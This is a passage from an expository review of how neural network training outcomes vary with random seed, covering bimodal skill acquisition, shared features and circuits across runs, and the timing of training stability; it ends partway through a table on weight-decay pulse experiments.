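Zhao, Qin and colleagues later used many more seeds to study such clusters in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2026). They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds at each network size, and then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs formed two groups, one with high accuracy on the longer sums and the other with low accuracy.

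Every run with a single-layer network failed on the longer sums, though these networks perfectly added numbers of the lengths seen in training. Successful runs appeared abruptly once the networks had at least three layers, or at least two attention heads per layer. (Attention lets a transformer use earlier tokens when it processes a later one, and each head has its own pattern of which tokens to use.) The share of successful runs then rose gradually with network size.

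If a share $p$ of runs succeed and the two groups' average scores differ by $d$, the split adds

$$p(1-p)\,d^2$$

to the variance between runs. This is zero when all runs succeed or all fail, and largest when half succeed. Runs can therefore agree about a skill because it is easy for all of them or because it is out of reach for all of them, and they disagree most in between.

Larger networks do not always succeed more often. On a counting task, average accuracy fell as network size increased over some ranges. Average accuracy among successful runs kept rising, so the overall average fell because a smaller share of runs succeeded.

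#### Does the scoring create the two groups?

Skeptics argue that apparent jumps in ability often come from all-or-nothing scoring. The objection is reasonable here, because a sum counts as correct only if every digit is right. A network that gets each digit right 99 percent of the time, independently, will get about 67 percent of 40-digit answers right, while one that gets each digit right 95 percent of the time will get about 13 percent. A modest difference in accuracy per digit could therefore look like a split between success and failure.

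Zhao and colleagues therefore also scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, which changes smoothly as a network improves, and the runs still fell into two groups. The two groups also appeared under a smooth measure in both of the language experiments below, where a statistical test rejected a single-peaked distribution. The distribution of loss on general text, however, had a single peak across the 80 runs the team examined.

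#### Two tests with language

Training a large language model hundreds of times would be very expensive, so the team approximated separate runs by starting from an existing model, Qwen2.5. They made 80 versions of it, each with the weights in the last attention layer and output layer replaced by random ones from a different seed. Then they trained each version further on a mixture of news articles and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question.

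When MMLU made up 5 percent of the training mixture, most runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near zero. At 10 percent, the runs split into two groups, one scoring near zero and the other at or above 25 percent, the score expected from random guessing. Above 20 percent, all 80 runs scored at about chance or better. A larger model with 1.5 billion parameters did so consistently at 10 percent.

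These results are weaker evidence about full training runs than the addition experiment is, because all the versions inherited most of their weights from one model. The skill involved is also narrow. The models that scored near zero failed to answer in the required format, so the two groups differ mainly in whether they can follow that format.

The other experiment trained small language models from scratch to turn statements into questions. In English, "The dog that can swim has barked" becomes "Has the dog that can swim barked?" The correct rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb, "has". A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary verb in the sentence, which would produce "Can the dog that swim has barked?" Every question in the training data was consistent with both rules, although other sentences in the data could favor one rule or the other. The test used questions for which the two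 rules give different answers.

When 90 percent of those other sentences favored the correct rule, most three-layer networks scored around 70 percent, which means they applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer networks scored 100 percent and some scored zero, so the larger networks each applied a rule more consistently but differed more from one another. Even when all of the sentences favored the correct rule, some runs adopted the wrong one.

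### Why a skill may arrive at random

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, investigated what changes inside a model when it acquires a skill. They used ten Pythia seeds at each of the five PolyPythias sizes. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated series of numbers, for example by predicting "9" after "1 … 9 1 … 8." They counted the skill as acquired at the first checkpoint where the model gave the correct token the highest probability.

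Some of the smaller models never acquired this skill. At 160 million and 410 million weights, all ten runs acquired it, but at different points in training, and larger models tended to acquire it earlier. The probability of the correct token usually jumped between one checkpoint and the next. Whether runs match on this skill therefore depends partly on when training stops, because only some may have it halfway through, even if all of them have it by the end.

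The jump coincided with a change in attention. Before it, the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly over the earlier tokens. Afterward, one head focused on the previous token and another on the token to be copied. To test whether these patterns caused the improvement, the team transferred the attention patterns of 16 heads from the checkpoint just after the jump to the one just before it. The earlier checkpoint then performed nearly as well as the later one.

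This is good evidence that the attention patterns were what the earlier checkpoint lacked. The effect may be somewhat overstated, because the team chose the 16 heads that most raised the correct token's probability on the same example. The finding is less likely to be specific to one task, because the results were similar on pattern completion and on identifying whom a sentence refers to.

#### Searching for the right tokens

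Natural text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues also designed a task that has one. The input is a string of 16 random bits. Each output bit depends on three of them and equals 1 if an odd number of those three are 1s. The network has to learn which three input bits matter for each output bit.

There are 560 possible sets of three bits, and finding two of the right bits doesn't help, because without the third, a guess at the answer is still right only half the time. Hinton and Nowlan's simulated organisms faced a similar problem when near matches earned no reward. The network's loss stayed flat for long periods, then dropped suddenly when the network learned another output bit. Runs with different seeds learned the output bits in different orders and at different times.

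When the team biased the network's attention toward the correct input bits from the start, the network learned the task smoothly and almost immediately, so finding those bits was the slow part. Tasks were hardest when each output depended on about half of the input bits, which is also when there are the most possible sets of that size. With 32 input bits, networks learned almost nothing within 10,000 steps unless each output depended on a single bit or on all of them.

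#### Late runs and different solutions

This search explains why a run may be late, but some runs fail for other reasons. In the addition experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained the networks until they had mastered sums of familiar length, and some still failed on longer ones. In the question experiment, runs that scored zero had consistently learned the wrong rule. More training on the same data would do little to change these networks, because their solutions already worked on the training examples.

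If a run is only late, it is easier to fix, since training it longer may be enough. A run that has settled on another solution probably needs different data, such as questions for which the simpler rule gives the wrong answer.

### Evidence from larger models

Most of these experiments used models with fewer than a billion weights. In the largest multi-seed set that van der Wal and colleagues describe, Madaan and colleagues (2024) trained ten models with the seven-billion-weight Llama 2 architecture on 210 billion tokens each. They did not release the checkpoints, so other researchers cannot test those runs for new kinds of disagreement. Zhao and colleagues cite this work as evidence that behavior on unfamiliar data can vary substantially between seeds even at larger sizes.

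Greater size can make some traits more canalized and others less so, so the smaller models show no simple trend to extrapolate to larger ones. Larger Pythia models agreed more closely on next-token probabilities and acquired elementary skills more reliably. But the only two PolyPythias outliers were at the largest size, and larger networks split more sharply in the question experiment.

### Is this cryptic variation?

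Runs that match on familiar data but differ on unfamiliar data resemble flies whose hidden gene variants show only under stress. The comparison suggests that agreement under ordinary conditions is poor evidence of agreement under unusual ones. It also fits Jordan's finding that a run's weaknesses depend on the kind of unfamiliar image, just as different strains of fly developed different deformities when Hsp90 was impaired.

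But cryptic variation in flies is largely genetic, while runs that differ only in seed share a training recipe and are more like clones. The experiment by Milton and colleagues is a closer match, since a shortage of Hsp90 made nearly identical flies differ more in bristle number. The match is still imperfect, because those flies were short of Hsp90 during development, whereas Jordan's networks trained normally and were shown drawings only afterward.

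Testing finished networks on drawings reveals differences that training has already produced. It does not make training more sensitive to the seed. Under the criterion for comparing recipes, decanalization requires the same trait to vary more under the same perturbation, so a new test doesn't qualify because it changes the trait. The MMLU experiment comes closer because only the training conditions changed, not the test. Reducing the share of exam questions from above 20 percent to 10 percent split fairly uniform results into two groups.

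Runs can also have hidden differences without a capacitor. Training reduces errors on familiar data in every run, so it tends to remove differences that affect those data but can leave differences that matter only on unfamiliar data. Selection filtered variation in wild strains in a similar way, which made Hsp90 look like a general buffer.

Behavioral tests also cannot rule out hidden differences between runs. They detect only differences that change the outputs on the tested inputs, and two runs can produce the same outputs on all of those inputs through different internal computations.

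## Do separate runs build the same features and circuits?

Networks from separate runs often hold much of the same information, but they tend to store it in different neurons, particularly in deeper layers. It is harder to establish whether they use that information in the same way, and researchers have answered this in detail only for small tasks such as arithmetic.

The claim that two networks that classify animals have both "learned fur" could mean three things. Both networks may contain the same *information*, so an observer could tell from the activity inside either one whether a photograph shows fur. They may carry that information in the same *components*, such as a neuron that responds to fur. Or they may follow the same *algorithm*, such as using fur to rule out reptiles. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

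### Matching neurons one by one

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image networks on ImageNet from different initial weights. All four reached between 58.65 and 58.84 percent accuracy. For each neuron in one network, the team searched the same layer of another network for the neuron whose responses to the same images correlated most strongly with the first neuron's.

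In the first layer, 17 percent of neurons had no counterpart with a correlation above 0.5. The share rose to 37 percent in the second layer, 63 in the third and 92 in the fourth, then fell to 75 in the fifth. Some first-layer neurons had nearly perfect counterparts, while the worst-matched had correlations of only about 0.3.

A missing counterpart does not mean missing information. Suppose that two neurons in one network respond to independent features $x$ and $y$, which vary equally. Two neurons in another network respond to

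$$\frac{x+y}{\sqrt2} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{x-y}{\sqrt2}.$$

Suppose two neurons in one network respond to uncorrelated features $x$ and $y$ with equal variance, while two neurons in another respond to $x + y$ and $x - y$. Adding and subtracting the second pair's responses recovers $x$ and $y$ exactly, up to a scale factor, yet no neuron in one network has a correlation above 0.71 with any neuron in the other. If each neuron in the second network instead mixes eight such features evenly, the highest correlation is $1/\sqrt8 \approx 0.35$. Every neuron would then fail a matching test that requires a correlation of 0.5, although the two layers hold the same information.

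Li and colleagues therefore also tried to predict each neuron from a weighted combination of neurons in the other network, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. In the first layer, an average of 4.7 neurons gave a good prediction, which is good evidence that the networks share information there. In the second, an average of 2.5 neurons did nearly as well as a combination fitted without the penalty, but both predictions were rough. In the deeper layers, predictions were poor even without the penalty, and the team could not tell whether the networks held different information or the fitting had failed.

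Language models appear to share even fewer individual neurons. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2024) compared how neurons in five GPT-2 models with different seeds responded to 100 million tokens. Only 1 to 5 percent of neurons responded consistently to the same inputs across models. One likely reason is superposition, in which a network spreads each feature over many neurons and uses each neuron for many features.

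Language models with similar overall performance can also differ in their middle layers. Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, trained models on different kinds of symbolic data before giving them all the same 100 billion tokens of text. A model trained first on logical derivations and one trained first on formal languages, such as strings of matching brackets, both finished with a perplexity of 11.074. But the logic model's middle layers were less similar to an ordinary model's, as measured by CKA, than the formal-language model's were. The logic model also averaged 87.4 percent on 17 language tasks, compared with 80.3 percent for the other. Because the two models' early training data differed, the experiment does not show how often a change of seed alone would produce such a difference.

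### Joining networks after reordering their neurons

Measuring the loss barrier between two networks after permutation matching is a stricter test than looking for similar neurons, because finding similar neurons does not show that the whole networks are interchangeable.

In 2022, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that reordering can connect separate runs. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) says the conjecture places the reordered networks in "a single approximately convex low-loss basin." A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

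Even if every pair of networks can be connected, the networks may not all share one such region. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) distinguishes a weak version of the claim, in which every pair has some reordering that connects it, from a strong version, in which one reordering of each network connects it to all the others. The strong version puts all the networks in one region, but under the weak version, researchers could reorder networks B and C so that each connects to A and still find a barrier between the reordered B and C.

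Even the weak version has clear exceptions. Ainsworth and colleagues, who developed some of the best-known matching algorithms in *Git Re-Basin* (2022), list two conditions under which matching fails:

- The networks are too narrow, as in the *BUMP* experiments. A wide layer may have room for most of the useful features, while narrow layers in separate runs may settle on different selections of them.
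- The architecture has few interchangeable neurons. ConvNeXt, a family of image networks, processes many channels separately, which leaves fewer ways to reorder them without changing the function.

Large barriers can also remain on harder tasks. *Model Merging* (2026) reports that on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, two matching algorithms left average barriers of roughly 0.9 to 1.5 for ResNets at eight times the base width.

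Other networks connect only when researchers allow changes besides reordering. In many transformers, researchers can rotate the list of numbers that passes between layers, like the axes of a graph, and adjust the surrounding weights so that the output stays the same. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) searched over both rotations and reorderings. This removed the barrier between separately trained image transformers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which ordinary matching had not done. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* reports success with networks that send each input to a few of their many subnetworks, and *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) applies this kind of test to public vision and language models.

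However, a connection that needs a rotation is weaker evidence of matching components. After a rotation, each number in one network may correspond to a mixture of hundreds in the other, as in the example with $x$ and $y$. In that case, the two networks share a space of information and a compatible way of processing it, rather than individual neurons.

### Two ways to add on a circle

To compare the algorithms that networks learn, researchers need a task simple enough that they can work out what each network is doing. The standard example is modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number $p$. On a clock face, $p = 12$, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

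In 2023, Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer performed this task. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named that method the "clock" and found a second, which they named the "pizza." Both methods start by placing each number on a circle:

$$E_a = (\cos wa,\ \sin wa), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{p}.$$

The whole number $k$ is the frequency, which determines how far apart neighboring numbers lie on the circle.

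The clock method multiplies the coordinates of the two inputs $a$ and $b$ to add their angles:

$$\cos wa\cos wb - \sin wa\sin wb = \cos w(a+b),$$
$$\sin wa\cos wb + \cos wa\sin wb = \sin w(a+b).$$

It then gives each possible answer $c$ the score

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos w(a+b-c),$$

which is highest when $c$ is the correct remainder.

The pizza method averages the two points instead:

$$\frac{E_a+E_b}{2} = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

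This contains half the required angle, so the network has to double it. It can do so with absolute values, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. The final score is approximately

$$Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c).$$

The extra factor makes the pizza method unreliable when the two inputs are opposite each other on the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite, as are 2 and 8. Both pairs average to the center, where the score is zero for every answer, so the method can't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. Zhong and colleagues used $p = 59$, which has no exact opposites, but nearly opposite numbers still give a weak signal. The networks compensate by using several circles with different frequencies. When the team removed all but one circle from a pizza network, its accuracy fell from 100 to 32.8 percent.

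The same factor also shows which method a network uses, because it depends on $a-b$ and the clock score does not. For single circles in that network, the pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance in the scores, and the clock formula about 75 percent. Zhong and colleagues confirmed the angle-doubling step by checking the layer's output for every input. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explained that the layer doubles the angle by numerically approximating an integral.

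#### How often each one appears

The clock method needs multiplication, which attention can provide, while the pizza method uses absolute values, which ordinary layers can easily compute. Zhong and colleagues therefore varied how much a transformer could use attention, from a fixed, uniform pattern to normal attention. Transformers with less use of attention mostly learned the pizza method, and those with more mostly learned the clock method. In wider networks, it took more attention for clocks to become the usual result. At a width of 1,024, after several tries, the team found a network that used the pizza method even with normal attention.

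The ratio of clocks to pizzas depends on which settings researchers sample, so no single ratio would mean much. Most runs used neither method in a clear form. Among one-layer transformers that solved the task perfectly, only 34 percent arranged the numbers in circles. Among those with two to four layers, the share was between 6 and 12 percent. The rest arranged them in lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues did not analyze in detail, leaving that to later work.

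Much of this variation came from changing the recipe as well as the seed. Among networks with circles, the choice of method looks fairly well canalized at settings far from the boundary between clocks and pizzas, and seems to depend more on chance near it. But so many networks lack circles that it is hard to claim the internal arrangement as a whole is canalized.

### Are clock and pizza really different?

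McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which makes it possible to identify a number from several remainders. For example, several numbers from 0 to 11 leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, and several leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, but only 10 does both.

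The networks do something similar with circles, but each circle narrows the candidates only approximately. Suppose the correct answer is 20 and $p = 59$. The correct answer scores 1 on every circle. On a circle with frequency 1, the wrong answer 21 is right next to 20 and scores 0.99. On a circle with frequency 20, the two are far apart, and 21 scores −0.53. The total over both circles is 2 for the correct answer and only 0.46 for the wrong one. McCracken and colleagues prove that, with randomly chosen frequencies, the number of frequencies needed to separate the correct answer clearly from all the others grows only with the logarithm of $p$.

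They tested this account on transformers and simpler layered networks with one to four layers, using many seeds and values of $p$. In the first layer of every network type, most neurons responded to each input in a simple wave pattern. Replacing these neurons with fitted waves generally preserved the networks' accuracy. The number of frequencies also grew roughly as predicted. One exception was a single-layer network without learned embeddings (adjustable representations of the input numbers), which used nearly every available frequency. Adding layers or embeddings caused a switch to a few frequencies, but the team could not explain why.

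The two sets of equations remain different. McCracken and colleagues say that very different clock and pizza circuits can carry out the shared algorithm, just as two programmers can implement the same search procedure with different data structures. A researcher who wants to know why a network struggles with nearly opposite numbers still needs to know whether it contains a pizza circuit.

Later papers differ in how they describe these networks. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) hypothesizes that clocks, pizzas and related networks all approximate one mapping, from pairs of angles to their sum, through different intermediate steps. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), which studies modular multiplication, still cites the clock and pizza as evidence that one task can have multiple algorithmic solutions, but it also cites work that unifies them.

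The results also do not explain the networks without circles. Zhong and colleagues looked at how the embeddings are arranged, while McCracken and colleagues looked mainly at the neurons that receive them. A network without circular embeddings could still have neurons that respond in simple waves, so the high share of noncircular networks does not refute the unified account.

#### The same features by different routes

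A network can also reach the same features by a different course of training. In grokking, a network fits its training examples early but performs well on new ones only after much more training. *Same features, different encodings*, by Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and Stapleton, compares grokking with steady learning, in which performance on training and new examples improves together. The three tasks were modular addition, recognizing handwritten digits and classifying the phases of a simple model of a magnet.

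Networks learned the same features with both kinds of learning. On the magnet task, for instance, they learned to calculate the energy of each configuration. But how efficiently they encoded those features differed by as much as a factor of ten. The path of training therefore affected the encoding, but not which features the researchers identified. The team deliberately induced the two kinds of learning, so this is not evidence that changing the seed has the same effect.

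### A disturbance of one millionth

Small chance differences can rearrange a network's circuits even when the training procedure stays fixed. *Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) uses a training method that makes such changes easy to see. The method assigns each neuron a position in space and penalizes long connections, much as long nerve fibers use up energy and space in a brain. During training, it also swaps neurons within a layer when this shortens their connections. Most connections fade, leaving a sparse network with visible modules.

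One network trained this way on modular addition had three modules. Disabling any one of them reduced accuracy from 100 percent to between 15 and 34 percent. Liu and colleagues suggest that the modules work somewhat like voters, correcting one another's errors.

They then retrained from the same initial weights, adding random noise with a standard deviation of one millionth. The modules mostly stayed in the same positions, but the connections from the second layer to the output changed considerably. The team suspects that training has many branching points where a tiny disturbance can send a network toward a different solution. This resembles Waddington's landscape, but with several valleys close together.

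In a separate comparison of different seeds, the details again varied, but the networks repeatedly contained many groups of three first-layer neurons connected to a single second-layer neuron. The number of modules was also usually odd, as one might expect if the modules vote. Liu and colleagues judged these patterns from diagrams of a small number of networks, and the penalty on connections may favor such simple groupings. The patterns are therefore only suggestive evidence about this training recipe and don't show what happens in ordinary training.

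### Attention heads in language models

Researchers cannot yet write out a language model's full algorithm, but they can check whether a particular kind of component recurs across separate runs. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) looked for "1-back" attention heads, which attend mostly to the token just before the current one. Such heads should be useful to almost any language model, since the previous word helps a lot in predicting the next.

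Trott examined nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. At 16 checkpoints, each model read ten stories. For every head, Trott calculated the average share of attention that went to the previous token:

$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i,\,i-1),$$

where $A_h(i,j)$ is the attention that head $h$ pays to token $j$ while processing token $i$, and $n$ is the number of tokens in a sentence. The highest value in each model rose sharply around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. A single curve based only on the training step accounted for 95 percent of the variation across all seeds and sizes. In larger models, the heads appeared slightly earlier and reached higher values.

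The heads' locations were less consistent. In the smallest models, the heads usually appeared in layer 3 or 4, depending on the seed, and their location also varied across seeds in the larger models. Only the layer matters here, because heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily.

Differences in timing of a few hundred steps could go unnoticed, because most of the checkpoints came from the first 1,000 steps and there were wide gaps around the rise. Trott also reports an average correlation of 0.99 between models of the same size trained from different seeds, but any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will be highly correlated. Trott defined the heads by where they direct attention and did not test what happens when they are disabled, so the results show that the same kind of component appears but not whether every model uses it in the same way.

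The runs develop similar heads between steps 256 and 2,000, the same period in which Fehlauer and colleagues, who also used Pythia seeds, found that different runs' predictions move apart. One possible explanation is that the heads give every run access to context, and each run then learns to use it somewhat differently.

Tigges and colleagues (2024) followed several circuits through training in Pythia models of different sizes. The circuits emerged after similar amounts of text, and the same general algorithm persisted even when different heads took over parts of it. The study compared model sizes and checkpoints rather than many seeds, but it suggests that a circuit shouldn't be identified by a fixed list of heads.

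### When the measuring tool has a seed

Because neurons in language models often respond to many unrelated things, researchers increasingly look for features with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rewrite the activity of a layer as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i z_i d_i.$$

Here $x$ is the layer's activity, $b$ is a constant, each $d_i$ is a dictionary entry, and $z_i$ is how strongly that entry is present. Most of the $z_i$ are zero for any given input. Ideally each entry corresponds to one understandable feature, such as text about dogs.

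But the autoencoder also starts from random weights, so its results can vary even when the network under study stays the same. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 entries on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. Only about 30 percent of features were shared across different seeds. Features also differed between seeds in other models and layers, and how much they differed depended on the type of autoencoder.

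The missing 70 percent may still be real features. For example, one dictionary may have a single entry for dogs while another has separate entries for large and small dogs, and both may reconstruct the layer well. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder's features are a useful way to divide up a layer's activity rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

Suppose that autoencoders trained on two separate language models share 25 percent of their features. If two autoencoders trained on one of those models share only 30 percent, most of the disagreement between the models may come from the autoencoders. The control is to train several autoencoders on each model and use the overlap within a model as the benchmark for the overlap between models. Without this control, unstable autoencoders can make a canalized recipe look uncanalized. A measuring tool that is too coarse can have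 the opposite effect.

### Convergence or many implementations?

These findings may mean that the task and data draw every run toward the same structure, and that most differences between runs are superficial. The successful matching of wide networks, the wave patterns in modular addition and the similar timing of 1-back heads all support this view. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed by Huh and colleagues in 2024, predicts that larger models trained on more data should represent the world more similarly. Consistent with this, Trott found that the development of 1-back heads was more closely correlated among larger models, though a single kind of head is a narrow test of the hypothesis.

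The other reading is that many mechanisms solve a task equally well, and chance helps determine which one a run develops. Evidence for this view includes the small share of neurons that recur in GPT-2, the barriers that remain between narrow networks, and the rearranged connections in Liu and colleagues' experiment. The clock and pizza algorithms also support it if the details of the calculation matter.

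The two readings are compatible when they concern different levels of detail, but convergence at an abstract level can be trivial. Any two networks that add correctly follow the algorithm "add the numbers." A claim of convergence is informative only if the networks could have turned out otherwise. An earlier proposal for a universal algorithm, covering modular addition and the combining of permutations, was informative in this sense, but Stander and colleagues contradicted it by finding a different kind of circuit in networks trained on permutations. McCracken and colleagues' account also makes predictions that could fail, such as how the number of frequencies grows, and those predictions have held up so far. Their success is better evidence for convergence than the fact that all the networks get the right answers.

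Biological circuits can produce the same behavior from different components. In 2004, Prinz, Bucher and Marder simulated about 20 million versions of a small nerve circuit that controls the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. Very different combinations of cell properties and connection strengths produced nearly the same rhythm. Selection on the rhythm alone would not favor any one of these combinations. Training is likewise unlikely to make runs agree on their components when different components give the same loss, unless something in the training setup, such as a penalty on long connections, favors one arrangement.

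## When during training does the outcome become fixed?

Different parts of the outcome become fixed at different times. In image networks that start from random weights, a tiny disturbance at the first step is enough to send training to a different solution, but the same disturbance has much less effect once training is 0.5 percent complete. Other parts of the outcome, such as the exact final weights and how soon the network learns to handle new examples, can stay undetermined far longer.

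### Returning to a path

Waddington used "homeorhesis" for the tendency of a developing system to return to its path after a disturbance. The more familiar term, homeostasis, means returning to a steady state, as when body temperature comes back to 37 °C. An embryo keeps changing, so it has no steady state to return to. A limb that fell behind in growth would have to catch up to the size it should have reached by then.

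Falling sensitivity to disturbances is a weaker property than homeorhesis. A late disturbance may do little harm because training undoes it, or because the change persists but is harmless. The final loss looks the same in both cases, so researchers have to track the gap between a disturbed copy of the network and an undisturbed one as training continues. The gap shrinks only if the disturbed copy is returning to the undisturbed path.

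A very small model can show both. Suppose that its output is

$$f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2,$$

and that its only training example has inputs $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$ and a target of 1. Training moves $w_1$ toward 1 and never touches $w_2$, which has no effect on that example. If someone disturbs $w_1$, every later step removes part of the disturbance until nothing is left. If someone disturbs $w_2$, the change stays there to the end.

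More generally, one step of gradient descent multiplies a small disturbance by about

$$1 - \eta h,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $h$ is the curvature of the loss in the direction of the disturbance. Where the loss curves upward, as in a valley, the disturbance shrinks, provided the steps are not too large. Where the loss is flat, it stays the same size. Where the loss curves downward, as on a ridge, it grows.

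### The early unstable period

The idea that training is unstable at first and stable later comes largely from Frankle and colleagues, whose copying experiment first appeared in 2019, and from Fort and colleagues (2020). According to Kwok and colleagues, both groups found a loss barrier between copies that were made near the start and then trained with different noise, but not between copies made after the first few passes through the data. Fort and colleagues also found that a linear approximation can describe training fairly well after the chaotic start.

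*The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok et al., 2025) located the sensitive period more precisely by applying single disturbances during training. Its main experiment trained a 20-layer image network on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps. At the start, changing the weights by 0.01 percent of their initial size led to a large barrier, as did a tiny change to one weight. After 0.5 percent of training, or about 125 steps, the same disturbances led to much smaller barriers. Halfway through training, only disturbances of about 10 percent of the weights' initial size produced any barrier.

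A late disturbance also has less time to grow. This cannot explain the early drop in sensitivity, because 99.5 percent of training still remained, but it could explain some of the later decline. The learning rate fell steadily after the first 2 percent of training, so the steps after the halfway point contributed only about a quarter of the sum of all learning rates.

Freshly initialized networks reacted strongly to both an extra batch of data and random noise. Kwok and colleagues conclude that early instability comes mainly from the state of the network. Later in training, the direction of a disturbance mattered more.

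#### Width, depth and warm-up

Kwok and colleagues then looked for ways to make networks less sensitive. They extended the warm-up, the period at the start when the learning rate rises gradually, from 2 to 20 percent of training, which made the networks more stable. Replacing the 20-layer network with a wider one of eight layers and a similar number of weights helped more than any other single change they tried. Combining the two changes improved stability further, but disturbances at the first step still caused barriers.

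Because width and depth changed together, the experiment does not show which mattered. Kwok and colleagues also tested batch size and weight decay, but their main text and an appendix give opposite conclusions about both.

#### How the gap grows

In a chaotic system such as the weather, small differences can grow exponentially. The multiplication rule above suggests that training might do the same. If each step made a disturbance 1 percent larger, it would be about 21,000 times larger after 1,000 steps.

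Kwok and colleagues looked for this pattern, but neither the distance between the copies nor the barrier grew exponentially over training. The growth curves for small and large disturbances were almost indistinguishable. If the multiplication rule held throughout, a disturbance 100 times larger would leave a gap 100 times larger. The rule holds only for small disturbances, so the copies must soon have moved beyond its range. Kwok and colleagues leave open what determines the rate of growth.

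### Starting from a pre-trained network

Kwok and colleagues trained 50-layer image networks on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 (pre-training), then trained each further on the other dataset (fine-tuning). The pre-trained networks tolerated disturbances orders of magnitude larger than randomly initialized networks did. Fine-tuning from a checkpoint only 0.24 percent of the way through pre-training was more like training from scratch.

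But the weights of these stable networks did not return to their original path. The table shows what happened when the team disturbed a fully pre-trained network almost immediately after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 began.

| Size of disturbance, relative to initial weights | Final distance between copies | Loss barrier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 39.41 | 0.00 |
| 0.1% | 39.46 | 0.00 |
| 1% | 40.41 | 0.00 |

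The copies drifted about equally far apart even though the largest disturbance was a thousand times the size of the smallest. If training had corrected the disturbances, the final distances would have been close to zero. Pre-training made the choice of low-loss region very stable but did not produce homeorhesis in the weights.

More pre-training did not always lower the barriers. The team fine-tuned MultiBERT checkpoints from steps 20,000, 200,000 and 2,000,000 of pre-training on five language tasks. On two tasks, the last checkpoint led to the largest barriers. One of these tasks was to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. On that task, the last checkpoint was the least canalized starting point but also gave the best accuracy after fine-tuning, 91 percent compared with 84 and 89 percent for the earlier two.

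The team saw a similar loss of stability when they fine-tuned OLMo, a language model with a billion weights, on math word problems. In an image transformer, an extra round of training on ImageNet before fine-tuning was associated with barriers about ten times as large. These comparisons are limited, since each fine-tuning result averages only two runs.

Kwok and colleagues speculate that long pre-training fits a model too closely to its original data and leaves it brittle. They point out that the last MultiBERT checkpoint was less accurate than the earlier ones before any fine-tuning, scoring 44 percent on the question task against their 52 and 54 percent. But the task has only two possible answers and none of the models had trained on it, so all three scores could be little better than chance.

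### Disturbing a network before it generalizes

Yiming Lin and Yuxuan Wang apply Waddington's term directly to training in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*. In their tasks, a grokking network learns the training set but stays at chance on new examples for a long time, then improves quickly. The delay lets researchers disturb the network after it has fitted the training data but before it generalizes.

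Many sets of weights fit the training data, so something other than training accuracy has to favor one that generalizes. One candidate is regularization, a pressure toward simpler solutions. Lin and Wang used weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a fraction $\eta\lambda$ at each step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the weight-decay setting. In their main task this fraction was 0.5 percent, and the updates that reduce the loss counteracted the shrinkage.

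#### The weight-decay pulse

A pulse is a temporary change in weight decay. Lin and Wang saved the complete state of a run at some epoch $t_0$ (an epoch is one pass through the training data), changed the setting for 500 epochs, and then restored it:

$$\lambda(t)=\begin{cases}\lambda_0+\Delta\lambda, & t_0<t\le t_0+500,\\ \lambda_0, & t>t_0+500.\end{cases}$$

The saved state included the optimizer's memory and the random-number generator, so branches from the same point differed only in the pulse. At each starting point, the team tried five increases and five decreases, ranging in size from 0.05 to 0.25. In the main task, where $\lambda_0$ was 5, the largest pulse changed weight decay by only 5 percent.

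They measured the effect as a shift in the time of generalization:

$$\text{shift}=T_{\text{branch}}-T_{\text{original}},$$

where each $T$ is the epoch at which that network first reaches a chosen test accuracy. If the original run reaches 90 percent at epoch 9,000 and a branch does so at epoch 8,700, the shift is −300.

Lin and Wang started pulses every 25 epochs along the plateau, in three tasks.

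| Task | Training examples | Runs analyzed | Pulse starts | Branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether two numbers are both odd or both even | 304 | 30 | 8,119 | 81,190 |
| Decide whether three particular bits out of 50 contain an odd number of 1s | 550 | 24 | 8,975 | 89,750 |
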